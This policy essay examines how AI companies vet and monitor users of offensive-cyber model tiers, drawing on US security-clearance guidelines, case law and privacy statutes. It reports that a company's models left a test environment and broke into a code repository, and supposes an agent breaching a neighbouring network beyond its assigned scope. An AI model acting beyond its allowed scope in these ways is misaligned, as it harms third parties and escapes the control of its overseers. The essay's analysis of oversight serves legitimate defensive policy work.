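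Some security researchers think that point has already come. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes their complaint that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The complaint is strongest for routine work that open models already do well. It is weaker for flaws that only the most capable models can find, since companies restrict those models most.

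Other critics object to companies deciding who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described security firms spending two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and noted that selective access lets the companies make money from models they call dangerous. A vendor that Anthropic turns down may lose business to a rival it accepted. Clearance decisions also affect careers and contracts, but the officials who make them aren't selling anything to the applicant. Governments can also overrule the companies, as when an American export order in June cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency while some early testers kept their access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

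### The people nobody approved

A small group from a private Discord channel for people interested in unreleased models got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluated models for Anthropic, and the group used that person's access, along with information leaked from another company, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. They reportedly used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems (TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*).

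Better vetting of Glasswing partners would not have kept the group out, because it came in through a supplier. The group's source also claimed the group could reach several other unreleased Anthropic models. If so, the contractor's access was probably wider than any one evaluation needed, as Teixeira's was wider than his job needed.

### How much need-to-know the programmes already have

Like eligibility in the clearance system, approval in these programmes doesn't give anyone access by itself. At OpenAI, an organisation's administrator must enable Daybreak for particular users or a named project, and the user or the software must then turn it on for a request. Anthropic's business customers assign access to staff roles or workspaces, and on the upper two tiers they can add only members of the team named in the application. Every administrator counts towards the limit of 75 or 25 users, and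 an organisation that exceeds it loses access in every workspace until it removes someone.

GPT-6 Cyber is the closest equivalent to a compartment. Approval for Red makes an organisation eligible to ask for it, just as a Top Secret clearance lets someone be considered for SCI, but OpenAI keeps a separate list of approved organisations. OpenAI also accepts requests to the model only from network addresses on an agreed list, which makes a stolen credential much less useful.

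None of this quite amounts to need-to-know, because nobody judges whether the task at hand requires the capability. OpenAI's switch prevents a user from getting reduced refusals by accident, but a user who wants them for the wrong reason can still turn it on. Anthropic comes closer with Specialized Access, where applicants must describe what they can't do with Red Team Access, but it asks only once, and about an organisation's work in general. It also moved existing Glasswing members into this tier without reapproving them for the models they already used, although it tells new applicants that running critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify.

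The smaller subscriptions are looser still. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user, including anyone in accounts or marketing.

### A two-week job

Suppose a testing firm sends one employee to spend two weeks looking for weaknesses in a regional hospital's network. Anthropic would require the firm to get Red Team Access, which takes at least two weeks to review, and then separate approval for client work, which takes about another week. The reviews could easily take longer than the job, so the firm would have to apply before it knew who the client was. A freelance tester couldn't get Red Team Access. OpenAI's rules let an approved organisation test systems it doesn't own if it has explicit permission, but forbid giving clients access to Daybreak. As far as the published rules show, neither company would ask for the hospital's name or the dates.

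A need-to-know version would add a quick second step for firms that had already passed the slow one:

1. The firm registers the job, giving the hospital's name, the tester, the dates, the network addresses to test and the kinds of attack the hospital has agreed to.
2. The AI company asks the hospital to confirm, using contact details it found itself.
3. The company opens a project for this job alone, which works only with the tester's own security key and from the firm's network.
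4. Software compares the targets in the tester's requests with the list, and pauses the work if they don't match.
5. The project closes after fourteen days. A retest of the repairs needs a new one.

On the ninth day the tester might find that the hospital's network connects to a server belonging to an outside laboratory. An honest tester would want to know whether an attacker could get in that way. Under this scheme the tester would have to stop until the laboratory agreed, which might take longer than the five days left. Penetration testers already face this problem under their contracts, but the AI company's software would enforce the limit even when the client was willing to make an exception.

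Confirming each job would also take staff time. If 1,000 approved firms each took on two jobs a month, and each confirmation took half an hour, the AI company would need about six full-time staff. These numbers are invented, but the cost would be trivial for a large AI company. The delay would matter more to the firms. A hospital that has just been hacked wants help the same night, so the scheme would need an emergency route, and attackers would try to use it.

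Some of these limits are much easier to enforce than others.

| Limit | How an AI company could enforce it | What would get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Close the project on a fixed date | Code and findings the tester already has |
| Project | Separate login, approved users and network addresses | An approved tester who works on another target |
| Capability | Block whole categories, such as ransomware | Misuse of a permitted category |
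| Logging | Keep requests and answers for review | Work done with another model |
| Consent | Contact the owner of the target | A false owner, or systems with several owners |
| Purpose | Look for patterns over time | A careful attacker who resembles a tester |

### Consent and purpose

Consent to a security test is hard to prove partly because a network may have several owners. A hospital, for example, may rent its servers from a cloud provider and its patient records system from a software firm. Anthropic requires in-house and government testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems will authorise each test in advance, but it doesn't see the authorisations.

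Before a test, the AI company could verify control of the system by asking the owner to place a short code on it, as website owners do to prove they control a domain. This would work well for a public website but badly for hundreds of machines inside a hospital, some of them too old or delicate to alter. An intruder who had already taken over the website could also place the code.

A user's purpose is even harder to establish. OpenAI's policy defines cyber abuse to include "dual-use" activity that lacks proper authorisation or goes beyond what the owner authorised. A request for code that exploits a flaw can therefore be acceptable while the hospital's permission is in force and abuse once it expires, even though its wording is identical.

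Training a model to stay within the scope that researchers set, as OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes, solves part of the problem. OpenAI had reason to work on this, because in the summer of 2026 its own models had left a test environment and broken into part of an online code repository. A model that stays in scope would protect the hospital from software that would otherwise exceed an honest tester's scope. It would do little against a dishonest tester, who sets the scope and can claim that the victim is a client.

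### Matching access to credentials, or giving only results

Giving defenders stronger tools than the public gets, or giving them tools earlier, is often called differential access. The present tiers do this coarsely. A finer system would match each capability to a credential. For example, the volunteer who maintains an open-source program could ask for working attacks on that program, and a tester accredited for industrial control systems could ask about power stations.

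The volunteer's credential establishes what a vetter needs to know, because a software project's public record shows who maintains it. The tester's credential is less informative, because an offensive security certificate proves that someone can break into computers but is little evidence of whose computers they will break into. It does give the holder a reputation to lose. A finer scheme would also exclude competent people with unusual careers, who are fairly common in this field.

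Anthropic has proposed going further and giving many users no direct access, arguing in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly. Customers of its Claude Security product can have Mythos 5 scan their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they can't ask the model to write an attack. Partners are building similar products, some of which will return only a patch or a security alert.

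This applies need-to-know more strictly than the clearance system usually does. A ship's captain can similarly be told which waters to avoid without seeing the intelligence report. It would suit the hospital's own staff, who mostly want to know what to repair, but not the tester, who has to try one thing, see what happens and try another. The results can also be dangerous, since a description of an unrepaired flaw is useful to an attacker, and a person can submit code that belongs to someone else. But turning a listed flaw into a working attack takes more work, and the list is probably enough for most defenders.

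### Zero data retention and monitoring

Comparing requests with a list of agreed targets requires a person or software to see the requests. Many business customers want their requests kept private. Under zero data retention, an AI company keeps none of a customer's prompts or answers. The hospital would have good reason to want this, because the tester's conversations with the model would reveal the hospital's weaknesses.

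Misuse may be visible only across several conversations, though. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, existing safety systems that work with zero retention evaluate each interaction individually, so they could miss the connection.

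Anthropic requires business customers who use Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It conceded in a risk report that customers would dislike this. Its Cyber Verification Program also requires retention, and by default lets people review what the automated systems flag. But organisations with an exemption can use the programme for their own internal work with no retention. Anthropic also plans to let eligible companies store the data in cloud systems the companies control.

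OpenAI is trying to monitor use without keeping the text, through a system called Private Safety Processing. The system looks for patterns across related interactions, while the content stays on the customer's systems or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys the customer holds. OpenAI receives a limited warning signal, and its staff don't see the conversations. Customers who want to use GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention must set up Private Safety Processing first.

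OpenAI's method would protect the hospital's secrets better, but it leaves staff with little information when a warning arrives. Investigators who follow up a continuous vetting alert can gather the facts themselves, but here the customer holds them and may be the suspect. OpenAI could suspend access until the customer handed over the relevant conversations, but most of these customers would probably be innocent, and contracts would forbid some of them from showing anyone a client's data.

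Thirty days of stored conversations would cover the hospital job, but not a tester whose targets drifted from clients to strangers over six months. To catch that, an AI company would need to keep a smaller record for longer, listing each job's agreed targets, its dates and any requests outside them. The record would contain no attack code or details of security flaws, but it would still reveal which organisations had hired testers and when.

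## Which clearance guidelines would bear on misuse of offensive AI tools?

OpenAI and Anthropic ask applicants mainly for identity documents and professional credentials. Those don't determine how to treat a qualified applicant with past misconduct, such as a break-in at college, and a company that approves thousands of security researchers will meet many such people. American adjudicators handle these cases using the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which list thirteen categories of concern about a person, lettered A to M. The table rates the relevance of each one to an AI company vetting users of offensive cyber tools, though some of the ratings are debatable.

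| Guideline | For an AI user | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Partly relevant | Support for sabotage or terrorism matters anywhere, but a company with customers worldwide can't ask for loyalty to one country |
| B. Foreign influence | Partly relevant | A government could press a user to hand over access, but foreign ties are ordinary |
| C. Foreign preference | Irrelevant | A second passport is no evidence of an intention to attack anyone |
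| D. Sexual behaviour | Irrelevant | The main worries are blackmail and self-control |
| E. Personal conduct | Relevant | Covers lies during vetting and breaches of client confidentiality |
| F. Financial considerations | Partly relevant | Fraud is a warning sign; ordinary debt is a poor one |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Irrelevant | Concerns lapses of judgement, not malice |
| H. Drug involvement | Irrelevant | Has little to do with breaking into computers |
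| I. Psychological conditions | Irrelevant | Most people with a diagnosis are no danger to anyone's network |
| J. Criminal conduct | Relevant | Computer crime and extortion bear directly on the risk |
| K. Handling protected information | Relevant | Testers hold their clients' secrets |
| L. Outside activities | Partly relevant | A second job can create a conflict of interest |
| M. Use of information technology | Relevant | Covers break-ins directly |

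### How adjudicators weigh a bad fact

Each guideline lists disqualifying conditions, which may count against a person, and mitigating conditions, which may outweigh them. Under Guideline F, for example, unpaid taxes are a disqualifying condition and an arrangement to pay them is a mitigating one.

When a contractor's employee contests the refusal of a clearance, an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals hears the case. The government must first produce evidence of a disqualifying condition, but it needs less evidence than a civil court would require for a verdict. The applicant must then show why the condition should not count. Any remaining doubt goes against the applicant, so a person can lose a clearance on evidence too weak for a criminal conviction.

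The judge must also consider the whole person, using nine factors: the seriousness of the conduct, its circumstances, how often and how recently it happened, the person's age at the time, whether it was voluntary, any rehabilitation, the motive, the potential for blackmail, and the chance that it will happen again.

Braeman (2007), in *ISCR Case No. 05-13515*, weighed all nine factors for a young engineer who had hacked two satellite television services at college and shared the free viewing with family and friends. His good references and his openness about the hacking helped him, the latter because it left little for a blackmailer to use. His youth helped less, because Braeman thought a very bright student should have known better. She denied the clearance, partly because he had also lied about marijuana on his first application. She ruled in his favour on criminal conduct (Guideline J),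 so the hacking counted against him under Guideline E but not Guideline J.

Besides approving or denying a clearance outright, an adjudicator can approve it with a warning that another incident may lead to revocation, or with conditions such as extra monitoring or narrower access. An AI company could similarly give a doubtful applicant only defensive tools, or review their first few months of requests more closely.

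A few rules leave adjudicators almost no discretion. A 2008 law known as the Bond Amendment bars anyone who currently uses illegal drugs from holding a clearance, with no waiver. It also bars people who have served at least a year in prison from SCI and special access programmes, though an agency can waive this.

### The guidelines that bear on hacking

Guideline M is the closest fit. Its first disqualifying condition is "unauthorized entry into any information technology system", which includes a neighbour's router as well as a government network. Other conditions cover destroying data, blocking access to a system, and using one system to break into another. None of these requires a conviction. The mitigating conditions are the passage of time or unusual circumstances, minor misuse solely to get work done, an accident that the person promptly corrected and reported, and poor training. The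 2006 version gave lending someone a password as an example of minor misuse, but the 2017 version that replaced it dropped the example. Colleagues' passwords had played a part in the Snowden leaks four years earlier.

Guideline M also covers much conduct unrelated to hacking. Most Guideline M cases that reached hearings in the years before 2010 involved pornography on work computers, according to ClearanceJobs' *Potentially Affected Persons* (2010). In *ISCR Case No. 22-02433*, Price (2024) denied a clearance to an engineer whose employer had caught him visiting adult websites on a company computer at least 21 times in nine days. An AI company could copy the conditions on break-ins and leave browsing habits to employers.

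Guideline K covers companies' confidential information as well as the government's. It counts against people who look at material beyond their need-to-know, keep it in unauthorised places, or stay careless after a manager has warned them. A list of unrepaired flaws in a client's systems is a penetration tester's equivalent of a classified file. A tester who had kept such lists after the job ended, or shown them to friends, would be a worrying customer even if they had never broken into anything. One inadvertent lapse, promptly reported, would not matter much. An AI company would have to ask clients and employers about these lapses, since they are the ones who know about them.

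Under Guideline E, an applicant who refuses to answer questions will normally be denied clearance, and "deliberate omission, concealment, or falsification" on a form may be disqualifying. The applicant's best remedy is to correct the falsehood before being confronted with it. The equivalent lie to an AI company would be to claim that a hospital had agreed to a security test when it had not.

A rule against lying is only useful if the company can detect lies, and an AI company has far less information to check answers against than clearance investigators do. It could, however, ask applicants whether it has ever suspended one of their accounts, and check the answers against its own records. A false answer would be some evidence of dishonesty, although some people will have forgotten.

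Guideline J applies whether or not prosecutors brought charges, and a credible allegation can be enough. That breadth suits a system with hearings, where an applicant can challenge the accuser's story. It would be risky for a company that decides by email, because a business rival could make a false accusation. A company would do better to rely only on convictions and admissions for offences such as computer crime, fraud, extortion and stalking. A drink-driving conviction might disqualify someone from a clearance, but it is almost no evidence of what that person would do with attack code.

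Guidelines B and L are harder to adapt. Guideline B covers people whom a foreign government or group might manipulate or pressure into helping it. Adjudicators consider the country involved and the closeness of the ties, and give casual contacts little weight. AI users can face the same risk. For example, a researcher's parents may live in a country whose security service would like a working attack on a rival's power grid. But the researcher has done nothing wrong, and an AI company has no good way to judge how much pressure the family is under. Limits on the account, such as approved network addresses and a list of agreed targets, would reduce the harm without the company having to ask about the parents.

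Guideline L raises a concern about work for any foreign organisation, or for anyone who publishes on "intelligence, defense, foreign affairs, or protected technology". Read literally, it would flag a large share of security researchers, because publishing is part of their job. The idea of a conflict of interest is still useful, because a tester who also sells undisclosed flaws to a broker has a reason to keep quiet about what the model finds. The guideline's remedies would also work here. The tester would declare the second job and give it up if the reviewer found a conflict.

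### Two men who broke into wireless networks

The hearings office publishes its decisions without applicants' names, and two of them involve very similar hacking. Rivera (2011), in *ISCR Case No. 08-10804*, considered a 28-year-old network security specialist who had often broken into private wireless networks between 2005 and 2008, mostly as a student and to test his skills. He said he had emailed the owners, including a property company in Hong Kong, about their weak security. The government knew nothing about this until he volunteered it on his clearance application. Rivera granted the clearance about three years after the last break-in.

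In *ISCR Case No. 11-09056* (Coacher, 2014), the applicant was a retired Marine who had cracked the passwords of other people's wireless networks between 2006 and 2009. He too was curious whether he could do it, and he used the connections to check email and browse the web. Five years had passed by the time of the decision, and a colleague swore that he was the most security-conscious of the twenty administrators he worked with. But he had answered no to a question on the application form about unauthorised entry into computer systems. He said he had forgotten. Because he had told another agency about the break-ins seven or eight months before filling in the form, Coacher did not believe him and denied the clearance.

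Candour clearly mattered, but the two cases also differ in other ways. The Marine was in charge of his unit's network security at the time and told nobody what he had found. Coacher refused to excuse the hacking itself and thought curiosity made it worse. Rivera saw the same curiosity as a sign of immaturity that the applicant had outgrown. Each judge might well have decided the other's case differently.

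Later that year Rivera cleared another man with a longer history, in *ISCR Case No. 10-08384*. Around 2000 or 2001 the applicant had entered seven strangers' computers through openings left by malicious software. In 2008 he cracked the encryption key of a neighbour's wireless network. He disclosed both during interviews for a Top Secret clearance, and another agency later revoked his interim clearance. By the time of the hearing he was a penetration tester who taught junior staff to avoid his mistakes. Rivera reached the opposite decision from the other agency, although both were supposed to weigh the same kind of evidence.

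Personal conduct again decided a recent case under the current guidelines, *ISCR Case No. 25-00531* (Harvey, 2026). The applicant was a 23-year-old software engineer who, as an intern, had connected equipment from home to his work laptop and had once taken the laptop out of the building on a trip to McDonald's. Harvey found that time and circumstances had mitigated these lapses and some drug use, but still ruled against him under Guideline E (personal conduct), where the government had accused him of hiding both the lapses and the drug use on his application. He had disclosed using LSD once but not his marijuana use, which an investigator learned about from a friend.

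### A researcher who broke into a school network at sixteen

Suppose a 26-year-old researcher applies for access to an AI model's offensive capabilities. At sixteen she broke into her school's network and read some teachers' files, but changed nothing. For the past ten years she has found flaws in software and reported them to the makers, who have credited her publicly.

An adjudicator would start with Guideline M, because she entered a system without permission, and might add Guideline J even if nobody had charged her. The mitigating conditions are strong, since ten years have passed, she was a minor, and she has not done it again. Most of the nine factors also favour her. But the break-in was deliberate, and Braeman's reasoning about bright students could apply to her too. Her reports to software makers are good evidence of rehabilitation, since they show what she does when she finds a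 way in. A patient attacker could build up such a record as cover, but ten years is a long time to do that. Rivera's penetration tester was about 17 or 18 when he entered the strangers' computers and about 25 when he cracked his neighbour's key, and he got a clearance. She would probably get one too, if she told the truth when asked.

She might not have to mention the break-in, because the question about unauthorised hardware and software that Harvey quoted from the clearance form covers only the past seven years. If an AI company asked whether she had ever entered a system without permission, and she said no, she would look much more like Coacher's Marine.

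Under an automatic criminal-record filter, her case would depend on whether the school had called the police. The table compares the two methods and includes the two men who broke into wireless networks, neither of whom seems to have faced charges.

| Applicant | Automatic criminal-record filter | Adjudicative guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher with a conviction from the school break-in | Refuse | Probably approve |
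| Same researcher, if the school handled it privately | Approve | Probably approve |
| Student who broke into networks and admitted it | Approve | Approved by Rivera |
| Marine who broke into networks and hid it | Approve | Denied by Coacher |

The filter would reject only the applicant with ten years of good conduct. It would probably also miss a competent criminal, since part of a criminal's competence is avoiding arrest.

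Individual judgement has faults that a filter doesn't. It is slow, and the student's case took two and a half years from application to decision. It also rewards people whose lives look settled. Rivera mentioned both men's marriages as signs of maturity, but it would be strange for an AI company to ask about marriage. People with loyal managers can also collect references that a freelance researcher cannot.

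A company could get much of the benefit by writing the mitigating conditions into its rules. For instance, it could approve an applicant whose only offence was a computer break-in committed before the age of 18 and more than five years ago, if the applicant disclosed it. Staff would then need to judge only the cases the rule didn't cover. The company could use the record search to decide which applicants need a closer look, but never to refuse anyone automatically.

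### Debt, drugs, sex and mental health

Governments ask about private life because someone with a secret affair or a gambling habit may be open to blackmail, and a person who can't control one kind of behaviour may not control another. According to ClearanceJobs, the hearings office's Appeal Board held that a judge should have treated an applicant's pornography addiction, with its repeated relapses, as a concern under Guideline D. By that account, the board's reasoning was about self-control, not morality. Many of the spies in Herbig's data also reportedly had debt problems.

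The same arguments have some force for AI users. A tester with large gambling debts could sell access to a criminal group, and someone in a violent mental crisis could do serious damage with a tool that attacks hospitals. Illegal drug use shows a willingness to break at least one law. A company that asked about none of this would ignore warning signs that governments have used for decades.

There are better arguments against screening for problems of this kind. A blackmailer gains less from an AI account, which the company can close, than from classified information. The problems are also so common that nearly everyone flagged for them would be innocent. Asking about them can do harm, which is partly why OPM narrowed its mental health questions. The guidelines forbid adjudicators to hold counselling alone, or sexual orientation alone, against anyone. Adjudicators can also consult medical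 experts, whereas an AI company's reviewers would be guessing from a diagnosis. Some of the questions may be unlawful for a private company to ask.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that FBI security staff had asked employees interview questions that intruded unnecessarily on activity the Constitution may protect. It partly blamed a lack of training and guidance, particularly for investigations under Guidelines A and E. Customer reviewers at an AI company would probably have less training than the FBI's staff, so they could overreach in the same way.

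When vetting customers, AI companies should leave out questions about sex, alcohol, drugs and mental health, and keep only the part of Guideline F (financial considerations) that deals with fraud, such as paying with stolen cards. They should rely on monitoring to detect customers who use the model to plan violence, whatever their medical history. The case for asking about debt is stronger for the few employees who could copy a model's files, though a two-person rule on copying would probably protect more than a credit check.

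### When a cleared person misuses an AI tool

The guidelines already cover government staff and contractors who misuse AI, although they don't mention AI by name. Guideline M counts against anyone who transmits sensitive or proprietary information to an unauthorised system, which a public chatbot usually is. The same act can fall under Guideline K, which covers handling protected information on unapproved equipment. This is true even if the information is unclassified and the person means no harm. ClearanceJobs' *Misuse of Information Technology and Your Security Clearance* (2025) warns that many clearance holders wrongly see such violations as mere workplace issues.

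ClearanceJobs' *ChatGPT and the Lessons Shaping Government AI Use* (2026) recounts a case, first reported by Politico, at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks. A senior official asked for permission to try a public AI tool. The agency's own security controls then flagged sensitive but unclassified contracting information in the official's use of the tool, and the agency began an internal review. Continuous vetting would not have found the problem, since no police force or bank had a record of it.

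Sharing even trivial material can count against someone's clearance. *ISCR Case No. 24-01381* (Lokey Anderson, 2026) describes a contractor's employee who sent colleagues phone pictures and screenshots of his government computer, including one of a training record and one of a spreadsheet from an Excel class. The screens carried an "unclassified" banner, but security staff told him that the images counted as classified. His employer dismissed him after five incidents, and the government later cited them under both Guidelines K and M, alongside many other allegations. Someone who uploads a similar screenshot to a chatbot to ask why a formula doesn't work could be cited under the same guidelines.

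The existing guidelines also cover offensive use. If a cleared administrator used an AI model to break into a former partner's email, the unauthorised entry would be the disqualifying condition, regardless of the tool used.

AI agents can carry out long tasks with little supervision, so a cleared tester might tell an agent to examine one network and have it break into a neighbouring one. Guideline M's condition on unauthorised entry doesn't mention intent, so the entry could still count against the tester. The mitigating condition for accidents would help if the tester stopped the agent and promptly told the network's owner and the right officials. An adjudicator would presumably also want to know whether the tester had set limits on the agent and was watching it, because carelessness that continues after a manager's warning is a separate disqualifying condition.

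The government might never hear about such an incident if only the AI company noticed it. Continuous vetting does not appear to include bans by AI companies. A cleared user who lost an account for attacking someone's network could keep the clearance until the victim complained, the employer found out, or the user reported it.

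## What may a private company lawfully check about its users?

What an AI company can lawfully check depends on where the applicant lives, whether the applicant is a customer or an employee, and whether the company does the check itself or pays another firm to do it. Unlike clearance investigators, it can't search police or intelligence records.

### What the government has and a company lacks

| What clearance investigators use | What closes it to a private company | Nearest lawful substitute |
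|---|---|---|
| FBI criminal records | 28 U.S.C. 534 and Public Law 92-544, which limit who may receive them | Court records and commercial background reports |
| Tax records | Section 6103 of the tax code, which makes them confidential | Records that the applicant agrees to release |
| Intelligence files | The Privacy Act of 1974 and the rules on classified information | Published sanctions lists |
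| Answers backed by criminal law | 18 U.S.C. 1001, which covers only false statements in federal matters | A contract, and fraud law in serious cases |
| Interviews under official authority | 18 U.S.C. 912, which bans posing as a federal officer | Calls to employers and referees |

Congress has given a few industries, such as banks and nuclear power plants, access to FBI criminal records, mainly to check staff. People can request their own FBI record, but the FBI releases it for their personal review, and someone could easily alter a copy before passing it on. Commercial background reports draw mostly on court records, which have gaps and can be matched to the wrong person when two people share a name.

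A clearance applicant who lies on the questionnaire risks up to five years in prison, while someone who lies to an AI company usually risks only a closed account. People can refuse to answer a federal investigator's questions about a neighbour, but they are probably more willing to talk to an investigator than to a software company.

An AI company can't get around these limits by sponsoring its customers for clearances. A contractor may request clearances only for people who need classified information for government work, and may not build up a reserve of cleared staff. Customers who want help testing a hospital's network have no such need.

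### Background reports on customers

The main American law on commercial background checks is the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. It applies when a company buys a report on someone's character, reputation or way of life from a firm that compiles such reports, and uses it to decide on matters such as credit, insurance or a job.

The buyer needs a purpose that the act permits, such as a legitimate business need in a transaction that the person started. An application for a trusted access programme might qualify, but some courts have read this purpose as covering only personal or household purchases, and a penetration tester is buying a professional tool. The applicant's written permission is a safer basis.

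If the company refuses someone even partly because of the report, it must notify them. The notice must name the firm that supplied the report and explain their right to get a free copy and dispute mistakes. It doesn't have to explain the company's reasoning. OpenAI's support staff can't explain the checks behind a Daybreak refusal, but if one of those checks were a report under the act, OpenAI would still have to send the notice. Whether an identity check by a firm such as Persona counts as a report probably depends on what it contains and how the company uses it.

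The act also generally bars a report from including an arrest more than seven years old that did not lead to a conviction, but federal law sets no time limit on convictions. For the researcher who broke into her school's network at sixteen, an arrest ten years ago without a conviction would drop out of the report, while an adult conviction could remain. California is stricter and generally bars the reports it regulates from including convictions after seven years. A court may also have sealed a juvenile case.

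A company that wilfully breaks the Fair Credit Reporting Act owes each affected person $100 to $1,000, plus any punitive damages. A faulty notice sent to 100,000 applicants could therefore cost $10 million to $100 million.

The act generally does not apply when a reviewer personally searches a court's website or when a company examines its own customers' requests, because no reporting firm is involved. American law therefore puts fewer conditions on monitoring users than on buying reports on their history, and monitoring is probably the AI company's better source of evidence.

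### Selfies, race and citizenship

Illinois has the strictest American law on biometric data. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act, a company must tell people in writing why it is scanning their faces and how long it will keep the data, and get their written consent. It must delete the data once the purpose has been served, and no later than three years after the person's last contact with the company. People can sue for $1,000 for a careless violation or $5,000 for a reckless one, without showing harm. Texas and Washington have similar laws, which their attorneys general enforce. A company can still run a live selfie check under all three laws if it gets proper consent and doesn't keep the scan indefinitely.

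No general federal law stops a company from refusing a customer because of a criminal record, but federal law does restrict racial discrimination. Section 1981, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866, gives everyone within the jurisdiction of the United States the same right to make contracts that white citizens have. The Supreme Court has applied it to private companies and read "race" to include ancestry and ethnic characteristics. An AI company that gave applicants with Chinese surnames extra checks would face serious legal risk, even if it thought espionage from China was its greatest threat.

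The law is less settled on whether section 1981 stops a private company from refusing non-citizens. In *Bhandari v. First National Bank of Commerce*, where a bank had refused a man credit because he was not a citizen, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that it does not. Congress then amended section 1981 in 1991 to make clear that it covers private discrimination. In 1998, the federal appeals court in New York held in *Anderson v. Conboy* that the section does stop private companies from refusing non-citizens.

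OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, where the federal appeals court held in 2024, in *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms*, that section 1981 also protects American citizens from employers who prefer foreign workers. A court that reads the law this way would probably protect foreign customers from citizenship discrimination too. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act forbids businesses to discriminate by citizenship or immigration status, except where federal law requires it.

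A company that excluded foreigners on its own initiative would therefore take a real legal risk. It would have a much stronger defence if it were following a federal order, such as the June 2026 export directive on two Anthropic models. Applicants living abroad would generally fall outside section 1981.

### Stricter rules for staff

American law often protects a company's employees more than its customers. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from asking staff or job applicants to take a lie detector test. The act doesn't mention customers, so an AI company could legally ask them to take the test, though the evidence on polygraph screening gives it little reason to do so.

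Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer must get a person's written permission for a background report and give them a copy before acting on it. Customers learn about the report only after the company refuses them. An employer's blanket ban on criminal records can also break federal job discrimination law if it excludes some racial groups more than others without a business need. Section 1981, by contrast, requires proof that the company meant to discriminate.

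California adds a rule that affects how companies vet the few staff who could copy a model's files. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) explains that an employer who hires a firm to investigate a candidate's background must disclose the nature and scope of the check, get written authorisation and let the candidate ask for the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because they don't want to show a suspected agent the assessment. But the rule also protects honest employees from secret and possibly mistaken accusations.

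### Europe's limits

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to an American company that offers services to people in the EU. Article 10 allows the use of data on criminal convictions and offences only under official control, or where EU or member-state law authorises it with suitable safeguards. The user's consent is not enough on its own.

Rules on background checks differ between countries, so a single worldwide check is impractical. Anthropic's upper tiers require organisations to attest that they carry out background checks, but some European employers may be unable to check criminal records for most jobs. Those employers could still comply if Anthropic accepts a check of identity, qualifications and past employers instead.

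Britain kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, and its Data Protection Act 2018 provides more grounds for using criminal data, including consent and preventing crime. But the Act makes it an offence for a company that serves the public to require customers, as a condition of service, to obtain their own criminal record through their legal right of access and hand it over. The Act also treats data about alleged offences as criminal data, so a company's list of accounts banned for suspected hacking could need its own legal basis, even if the police never saw it.

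Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person must be able to ask for a human review and contest the decision. Refusing someone a slightly more helpful chatbot would probably not count as a significant effect, but refusing a freelance tester a tool that clients expect them to use might.

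A company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever an outside firm's software recommends. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. An AI company's reviewer would need the time and authority to disagree with an identity firm's score.

### How the FBI screens laboratory staff

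Congress can let private organisations have people checked against government records without receiving the records themselves. It has done so since 2003 for laboratories that handle "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that could do the most harm, such as anthrax and ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the scheme, the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers university and company laboratories as well as government ones.

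The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* divides the work between the laboratory and the government. The laboratory decides who has a legitimate need to handle the material, and the Attorney General identifies the people who must not. The process combines the statute with steps in the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*:

1. The laboratory's Responsible Official, who answers for its compliance, sends the person's name to the CDC or the Department of Agriculture, which issues an identifying number.
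2. The person fills in a form called FD-961 and gives fingerprints. The Responsible Official reviews and signs the form, and the laboratory sends the package to the FBI.
3. FBI analysts search the records and decide whether the person is a "restricted person".
4. The FBI reports to the CDC or the Department of Agriculture, which grants or denies access.

According to the *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024), the FBI's searches include Canadian police data, immigration files, classified FBI databases, and mental health records from the Defense and Veterans Affairs departments. The laboratory does not see any of these records. An FBI records schedule at the National Archives describes the result of the assessment as a notice of whether the applicant is restricted.

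The disqualifiers are fixed by statute. They cover people who:

- face an indictment for, or have a conviction for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- are fugitives from justice
- use illegal drugs
- are in the country unlawfully
- have been committed to a mental institution, or found mentally incompetent by a court or similar body
- left the armed forces with a dishonourable discharge
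- are nationals of a country that the State Department lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents
- act for such a country's government or for a terrorist organisation.

The government must refuse all of these people. It may also refuse someone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism, violent organised crime or working for a foreign power, according to *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* in the eCFR, a continuously updated online version of the federal rules.

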